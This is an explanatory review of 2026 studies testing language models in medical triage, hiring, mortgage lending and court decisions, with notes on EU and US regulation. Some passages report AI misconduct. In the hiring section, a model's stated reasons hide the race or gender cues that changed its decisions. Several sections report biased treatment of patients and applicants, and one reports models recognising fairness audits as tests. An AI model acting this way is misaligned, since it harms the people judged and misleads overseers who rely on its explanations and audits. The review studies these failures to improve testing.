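OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on its website from 9 to 11 January (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and medical history, and one that added measurements such as blood tests and oxygen levels. They presented each of these 60 versions in 16 forms, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as cost or transport made it hard to get care. They collected one response to each form, 960 in all.

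The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency room now.

It also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. They accepted a single letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest.

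The chatbot did best in the middle of the scale. On vignettes with a single correct letter, it was right 93% of the time when the answer was B and 77% when it was C, but only 35% for A and 48% for D. When it was wrong on A, it mostly sent patients to a scheduled appointment and never to an emergency department. In the emergencies, it chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Digital Health put this figure in the headline of *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026), and the American Academy of Family Physicians repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

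### Four vignettes and two illnesses

The 64 responses come from only four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. According to the paper's supplement, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt included measurements and in 15 of 16 when it did not. For ketoacidosis, the counts were 5 of 16 with measurements and 0 of 16 without. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses.

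The 64 responses are not independent, because responses to the same vignette resemble one another, like those of agents in the same group. Treating each vignette as one observation gives four rates (81%, 94%, 31% and 0%) with a standard deviation of about 44 points. The 52% then has a margin of error of about 70 points either side, compared with about 12 if all the responses were independent. The study therefore gives almost no information about how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

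The rate of missed emergencies also depended on which illnesses the researchers chose. When reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%, but that is no better an estimate of the general rate, because the researchers again chose the mix of illnesses.

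Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. Its explanations fit this idea. In the asthma case, it often mentioned a warning sign but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Two illnesses are too few to establish the pattern, but testers can use it to choose which cases to try next.

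### When a friend says it is nothing serious

Only one of the study's eight planned tests of the patient's race, sex and circumstances gave a significant result. In the vignettes with two acceptable letters, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a comment from a friend or relative and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Shifts were four times as common with a comment. The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7, which is larger because it compares forms of the same vignette and uses odds instead of percentages.

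Some of these comments raised a false alarm, although the abstract describes the comments as playing down the symptoms. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with a single correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that chance could explain.

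The results support the narrow claim that a relative's opinion can change the chatbot's judgement in a borderline case, much as an irrelevant number can shift an estimate. They do not show that reassurance from relatives causes the chatbot to miss clear emergencies.

### Blaming the letter

OpenAI objected to the design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The paper's peer review file shows that a reviewer had raised a similar concern and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, then sorting the answers into categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording.

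Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. In the paper's first version, from March, they gave five models 17 scenarios of their own. One set of prompts copied the restrictions of the original study, and the other resembled messages that patients might type, with no restrictions on the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

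The team tested one asthma case 25 times in each of two formats, lettered choices and free text, with the same clinical details. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text, and two Claude models did so in both formats. The team concluded that forcing the models to choose a letter was the main cause of the failures.

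That conclusion itself depended on the wording of the prompts. The same version of the paper includes a check with the original study's prompts for asthma without measurements, which also required a letter as the answer. GPT-5.2, which had failed with the team's wording, chose emergency care in all 16 forms, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had succeeded with it, did so in only 7.

### A closer replication reverses the result

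Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran a more faithful test. They gave six models the original 60 vignettes, rewrote each one in the words a patient would use without removing any facts, and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Accuracy on the 60 vignettes | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

In the revised paper, switching from the original prompt to a patient's message with a free answer lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, whereas the first version had reported a gain of 6.4. The best combination was a patient's message with an answer restricted to a single letter. The team withdrew the general claim that natural conversation improves triage and narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. The differences are modest, and the main statistical tests overstate the certainty because they don't account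 for all six models answering the same vignettes.

The four emergency vignettes show much larger changes. This table counts the answers that recommended anything less than emergency care. Two figures appear where the two judges who scored the free text disagreed.

| Answers below D | ChatGPT Health, original prompts | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
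|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Readers could cite the 50% to defend the original headline or the 17% to dismiss it, although both figures come from the same six models and four patients.

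The first column is not directly comparable with the others, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They instead tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the basic form of each vignette, without the changes to the patient's circumstances. On those four prompts, ChatGPT Health had given one answer below D. Its other 32 misses came from forms that the closer replication did not include. The replication therefore shows that a rate near 50% is not a stable property of leading models, but it does not rule out the failures that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in ChatGPT Health.

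### How advice to be seen today becomes a missed emergency

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges to convert free-text answers into letters that could be compared with the physicians' answer. They told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical answer named the illness and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The judges scored many of these answers as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. D means going to the emergency room now, so the scale has no letter for seeing a doctor the same day.

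The under-triage rate depends heavily on which answers count as emergency advice. The two judges gave 96 scores to the free-text answers on the four emergency vignettes, and 48 of those scores (50%) were below D and so counted as under-triage. Counting the same-day answers on ketoacidosis as emergency advice would remove 15 of the 48 and reduce the rate to 34%. Also counting the answers on asthma without measurements, which advised patients to be seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or emergency department, would remove another 24 and reduce the rate to 9%.

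The judges also disagreed about identical text. In another condition, the team kept the original wording of the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette but let the models answer freely. One judge classed one of the six answers as emergency advice, and the other classed five.

But scoring does not explain the whole difference. The team collected new answers for each format instead of rescoring the same ones, so a model may have recommended something different when it had to pick a letter. Same-day advice can also be worse than emergency advice, because a patient with worsening asthma who is given a choice between a clinic and a hospital might choose the clinic and delay emergency care by hours.

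The correct answer is in dispute too. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay cases like the asthma one, but a physician who checked a sample of the results disagreed that it required D. Their own three physicians agreed closely with one another and cited guidelines, so one physician's disagreement is weak evidence against them. But asthma without measurements is the case that models most consistently rated below D in every format. This is the most robust finding of the dispute, and doctors may not agree that it is a failure.

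Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the format effect inside three small open-weight models. Compared with requiring a letter as the answer, allowing free text raised accuracy by 17 points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 points in a larger model of the same family. It also lowered accuracy by 7 points in the third model, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity during processing of the case description, and it separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. The information about urgency was weaker just before a model produced a letter. This suggests that the format affects how a model selects its answer more than how it processes the case, although the evidence is correlational and comes from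 models much weaker than the ones people use for health advice.

### Other emergencies and newer models

Forcing a chatbot to answer with a letter does not always make it under-triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes and asked them to assign each one of four urgency levels. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% CI 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 errors across all levels, 763 rated the case as too urgent. When a case needed an assessment within a week, they chose the right level only about 20% of the time.

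Each message in this test contained every fact needed for the decision and was typically more than 500 words long, which few people in a crisis would write. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level 63% of the time, so part of the measured error reflects uncertainty about the right answer.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates are well below 52%, but the questions were different, so the comparison does not measure progress.

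Sending low-confidence cases to a nurse would not have caught any of the 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, because the chatbots reported high confidence in all of them. They reported high confidence in about 96% of cases overall. Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT Health's confidence did not predict its accuracy once they compared responses to the same vignette.

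### A warning that appeared for the wrong patients

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Ramaswamy and colleagues then wrote more vignettes and found that the banner appeared in at least one response for only 4 of 14. It was not reliably more common for patients at higher risk.

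The argument about letters and free text hardly affects this finding, because the banner is separate from the triage answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not have tested the banner, since it is part of the product, not the underlying model. The 14 vignettes shared one artificial prompt template, so nobody knows how often the banner fails in ordinary conversations. But normal blood results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so a developer has good reason to fix the fault without waiting for a better estimate of how common it is.

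### Changing the patient and keeping the symptoms

To test whether a patient's identity affects medical advice, researchers keep the symptoms the same and change only the description of the person. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 emergency department vignettes, nine models and 23 identities. The team's larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases with 32 patient backgrounds each and collected more than 1.7 million responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

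The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend, and that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

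Ramaswamy and colleagues, in contrast, found no significant effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health. In the urgent and emergency vignettes with one correct answer, it under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. The true difference could plausibly range from 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. A study would need about 1,300 independent responses in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14.3% to 18.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues could therefore have missed a difference large enough to matter.

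Small samples can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In the ketoacidosis vignette with measurements, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time, so this vignette on its own is weak evidence of racial bias.

The studies also differed in what they measured and which patients they compared. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured only urgency and compared only Black with white patients and men with women. Their prompts stated the patient's race only when the patient was Black, so they were comparing prompts that described the patient as Black with prompts that didn't mention race. Omar and colleagues also varied income, housing, sexuality and gender identity, and the largest differences in their first study were in mental health assessments, which Ramaswamy and colleagues did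 not measure. ChatGPT Health may also have safeguards that the nine models lacked, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest, but their data cannot show this.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for another explanation. The researchers gave 12 models 100 cases of dizziness, presenting each case both without a stated patient identity and with 33 different descriptions of the patient. Identity made the most difference when the diagnosis was unclear, and less when the vignette contained clearer clinical information. Tests that use detailed vignettes with obvious answers may therefore miss a bias that would appear with a vague complaint.

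This follow-up also found the opposite of two earlier patterns. The models were 7.7 points less likely to recommend a mental health referral for homeless patients and 12.2 points less likely for Black transgender women. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for patients with low incomes. Both studies support the claim that a patient's identity can change a model's advice, but a hospital cannot infer from either one which patients its own tool would treat differently, or in which direction. Adjusting a model to refer homeless patients less often, to correct the bias in the 2025 study, would worsen the bias in the dizziness study.

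Models can also be biased in the patients they invent. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 invent 36,000 patients across 18 conditions. The share of Black patients was typically higher than in US statistics, by 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1. This matters for test design because researchers increasingly use models to write vignettes, and the resulting tests could contain many stereotypical patients and few unusual ones. The finding doesn't show that either model would give a Black patient worse advice.

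### What the results support

The evidence gives the maker of a consumer chatbot good reason to test how it responds to worsening asthma, repair an unreliable crisis banner, and check borderline cases with and without a relative's opinion. It does not support telling the public that such chatbots miss half of all emergencies. It also does not support telling them that the chatbots are safe, because even in the most favourable format, 17% of responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended less than emergency care.

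A tool for nurses needs a different test. Many hospitals record urgency as a category, so a tool that fills in that category has to choose one option, and it is realistic to make the model answer with a single letter. Prompts that include measurements are also closer to what a nurse would enter. Under these conditions, the six models chose emergency care every time for both asthma and ketoacidosis. That is encouraging, but it comes from only two vignettes. The hospital should add its own cases, including vague complaints, and vary the patient's identity in each. For a consumer chatbot, free-text answers and symptoms without measurements are more realistic, and the test should let the chatbot ask questions.

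### What the law requires

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do. Whether the law already requires this depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients. But OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and a product with this disclaimer may fall outside the device rules even if people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

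The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and imposes duties on risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone these duties, so a hospital needs to check which already apply to its tool. None of these laws sets a maximum rate of under-triage or specifies whether a test should use letters or free text. A maker could therefore meet a general duty to test for accuracy while choosing the format that gives the better figure.

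### Evidence from real use

Even an accurate chatbot may not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with a language model or with other sources of information. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases respectively, no better than the control group. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out important information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

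The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and the participants acted out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap. Still, a test with written vignettes would not have revealed the problem.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a step between vignettes and real patients, in which researchers would write the patient's answers in advance and score the chatbot's advice only after it had asked its questions. This would suit the models, since about 60% of their free-text answers depended on information the models did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Ranji (2026), in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test will be performance in real triage, where human clinicians currently do better.

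A hospital could run such a test without risk to patients by having the tool assess real cases while nurses make every decision without seeing its advice. Doctors would later establish which patients had needed emergency care. If the tool missed none of 59 independent emergencies, the hospital could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 5%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the hospital would need 299 emergencies without a miss. If 2% of patients had emergencies, it would have to follow about 15,000 patients.

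Conversation logs alone would not be enough for a consumer chatbot, because they record the advice but not what happened to the patient. Researchers would need users' permission to link the logs to medical records, and would have to contact people who never sought care. Otherwise they would miss some of the worst errors, such as advice to wait given to a patient who never reached a hospital.

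## What the hiring, lending and court experiments show

The medical researchers who changed only a patient's identity used a form of paired audit, a method economists use to study employers. The auditor prepares two files that differ only in a marker of group membership, usually a name, and attributes any difference in outcome to that marker.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the human results that serve as a benchmark. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later study of 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

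### How a paired audit works

Suppose an employer's screening agent reads 1,000 résumés twice, once with a Black-sounding name and once with a white-sounding one.

| | White version invited | White version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Black version invited | 380 | 50 |
| Black version rejected | 20 | 550 |

The agent invites 43% of the Black versions and 40% of the white ones, a gap of 3 points. Only the 70 pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap. The agent invites just the Black version in 50 of them and just the white version in 20, so the gap is (50 − 20)/1,000. Its standard error is √(70 − 30²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the employer had instead compared two separate sets of 1,000 résumés, the margin of error would have been about ±4.3 points, and the gap could have been due to chance.

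A paired audit that varies names measures the effect of the name, not of race alone, because a name can also suggest social class. It also cannot detect a rule that treats both versions of an application alike but affects one group more. For example, an agent that rejects everyone with a two-year career break would pass a paired audit on gender, even if it rejected far more women than men.

### Hiring tests that gave false reassurance

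Earlier audits had found that a short warning against discrimination removed racial and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. The study used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and tried four warnings. With a short prompt, the racial and gender gaps were close to zero.

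They then kept the warnings in the prompt and added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, as a real employer might. When the prompt used Meta's details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin.

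The details that mattered would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap seen with Meta's details disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, although that language had seemed a likely cause.

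Part of the change may come from how selective the models were. Mistral Small invited 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When nearly everyone gets an interview, a slight preference seldom changes a decision. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a name shifts each score by a fixed amount, lowering the invitation rate from 87% to 40% would almost double the gap. Mistral's gap grew about fivefold, so selectivity cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, an audit should reject roughly the same share of candidates as the employer does.

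The models' stated reasons would not have exposed the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from government work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would have had little reason to object to it.

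Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the models' internal activity. They found the directions that track race and gender, and set the activity along each to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, but it requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The edit also raised the share of candidates invited by one model, Gemma 3 12B, from 54% to 67%. Closing a 12-point gap entirely by inviting more of the disadvantaged group would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed more than the bias.

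An employer who tested any of these models with the short prompt would have been falsely reassured. The experiment was still simpler than real hiring, since the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Its models are also now old.

### Newer models in hiring

The best evidence against findings of racial bias comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring task, the racial gap was about 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded gaps larger than half a point. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, a rate far enough from 0% and 100% for a larger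 gap to appear.

The order of candidates mattered at least as much as their names. In rankings of four, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 of a place. This was roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Vohra and Ravikiran also show that an audit's results can be misleading when the groups it compares have applications of different quality. When they tested reworded instructions on a smaller sample, Black candidates seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that sample were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

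Another problem is that models can recognise a fairness test. When the researchers showed the models four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties may simply reflect identical content, since the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

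Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. The largest gap among them was 3.0 points, in a small Llama model. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from the earlier generation. The results are stronger evidence that one model's bias is a poor guide to the next model's, even when both come from the same company. For example, GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names, while GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap.

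Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found that names, including those associated with Indian castes, caused little or no bias in four models. They tested six answer formats on 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when the models compared two résumés, the order in which the résumés appeared affected which one they chose. Testing whether an agent responds to qualifications is essential, because an agent that invites every applicant would pass every paired audit but be useless for selecting candidates.

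These studies are consistent with the findings of Karvonen and Marks, whose models also looked fair with short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues gave the company's name and location but no careers-page text or top-10% rule. It is still unknown whether the newest models would remain fair with those additions.

The hiring evidence therefore supports requiring an audit of each screening system, using the employer's own prompt, job descriptions and rejection rate, and a new audit whenever the model or prompt changes. It does not support a ban, because the bias varies so much between systems and human recruiters discriminate too. Adding a warning to the prompt or having a person check the results is not enough. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

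### Mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), the best-known lending experiment, gave models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The gap was largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reports that the key phrase was "use no bias" and that lenders were not then relying on AI for key decisions.

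*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the team's later version of the study, covers several generations of models and also signals race indirectly, through names and locations. The racial gaps persisted, and the team now makes the weaker claim that changing the prompt can mitigate them. When the prompt left race out, the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. The recommendations can therefore still be useful without race in the file, but a lender cannot remove every clue to race, since valuing a house requires knowing where it is.

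Newer tests have found less bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open-weight models matched mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no bias, but the models' internal activity still carried racial associations, which grew stronger from layer to layer. These associations harm nobody unless they affect a decision, but given what happened to the hiring models, they are a reason to repeat the audit when the prompt changes. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models also showed no significant racial gap in loan approvals. Their ranking test for lending was less sensitive and could have missed a bias as large as the one that prompted their study.

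A paired audit tests whether a model treats applicants who differ only in race the same way, not whether Black and white applicants overall are equally likely to get a loan. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study of decisions by real lenders in the United States, found that differences in applicants' recorded risk, such as credit scores and debt, explained most of the racial gap in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. A model could treat both applicants in every matched pair identically and still reproduce the larger part of the gap, which comes from differences in recorded risk.

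The experiments support changing the instructions, which takes almost no effort, and then auditing the system with the new instructions in place. Citing the 2024 result as proof that current models discriminate could cause unwarranted alarm. It could also be falsely reassuring to rely on the 2024 remedy without testing it, because similar warnings failed in hiring once the prompts became realistic.

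### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military leader appeals against his conviction for helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question is whether he is guilty only if he directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

The experiment independently varies the precedent and the defendant's conduct after the crime. The precedent, an earlier ruling by the same court, supports either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant either regrets the violence and works for reconciliation, or shows no remorse and ridicules the court. This later conduct is supposed to be legally irrelevant, though Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge might treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intentions.

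GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The percentages below follow from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

| Convictions upheld | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent supports reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
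| Precedent supports reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Switching the precedent from conviction to reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points but had no significant effect on the judges' rate. Making the defendant unsympathetic raised the judges' rate by about 35 percentage points but did not significantly change GPT-4o's.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and ignores other considerations. Their claim that it also applies precedent correctly is too strong. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when the precedent supported reversal, and it followed that precedent less often than the students did. Upholding the conviction was permissible because the precedent was persuasive, not binding, but the model's behaviour also fits a general tendency to agree with the lower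 court.

The comparison with judges is uncertain too. Each percentage for the judges is based on about eight people. All 100 runs of GPT-4o concern the same case, and the model read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long for it.

Attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges failed. Posner and Saran told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still showed no significant response to sympathy, but the effect of precedent disappeared. A court or company that adds an instruction to change one behaviour should therefore check whether others have changed too.

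### Is following precedent a merit or a defect?

A second experiment found a sharper contrast with judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident dispute that researchers had earlier given to 61 federal judges. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which caps this kind of damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time.

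Following the law so consistently is a strength if courts should above all treat like cases alike. People can plan ahead when judges apply rules predictably, and a defendant should not lose an appeal for being unpleasant. On this view, the judges in the war crimes case were wrong to let sympathy influence them.

Legal realists, who hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and circumstance, can regard the same consistency as a defect. Rules sometimes produce unjust results in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, and judges who depart from them can correct the injustice and help the law develop. Law students also apply rules more rigidly than judges do, and Posner asked in a lecture whether people would want law students to be judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

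The realist defence works better for the war crimes case, where the judges' departures from precedent at least followed a recognisable moral consideration. In the accident case, sympathy made no difference and the rulings looked close to random. Some of those judges were applying a flexible standard, which may excuse part of the disagreement, but their inconsistency is not evidence of wisdom unless someone can identify the reason for it.

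Written opinions may not reveal that reason. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions, just as Claude never mentioned race when explaining its hiring decisions. The judges' omissions suggest why a model trained on published opinions might learn how judges justify their rulings but not everything that influences them. Comparing decisions on matched files can expose such influences in both people and models.

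Closeness to other judges' sentences is also a weak measure of quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and concludes that models can sentence more accurately. Suppose three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years for the same crime. Their average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A program that always answers 6 is only 1 year from the average, but this doesn't show that 6 years is closer to a just sentence. The average itself could be wrong, for example if judges as a group are too harsh.

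These experiments do not justify letting a model decide cases. They cover a few tidy disputes, and more data cannot settle how far a judge should depart from the rules. They also give no reason to ban judges from using AI for research. According to the law school's report, surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools in some way. A court that buys a tool for drafting opinions has good reason to require a paired audit that changes the precedent and the defendant's character separately, and to test whether judges rule differently after reading the drafts.

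### Legal duties and dates

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit workers, assess people's creditworthiness or help courts interpret and apply the law. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. One requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

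A system lawfully on the market before that date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this grace period does not specify whether a new language model or a rewritten prompt counts as such a change. The hiring experiments suggest that either can alter the result of an audit.

The regulation also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. An employer or bank that only uses a system is not required to do this. Checking whether a hiring rule rejects more real applicants from one group usually requires such data, while a paired audit with invented names does not.

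In the United States, laws against discrimination in employment and lending apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits compare selection rates between groups, so they could reveal the effect of a rule about career breaks, but they do not require testing the same résumé under different names. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

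## Turning a finding into a deployment rule

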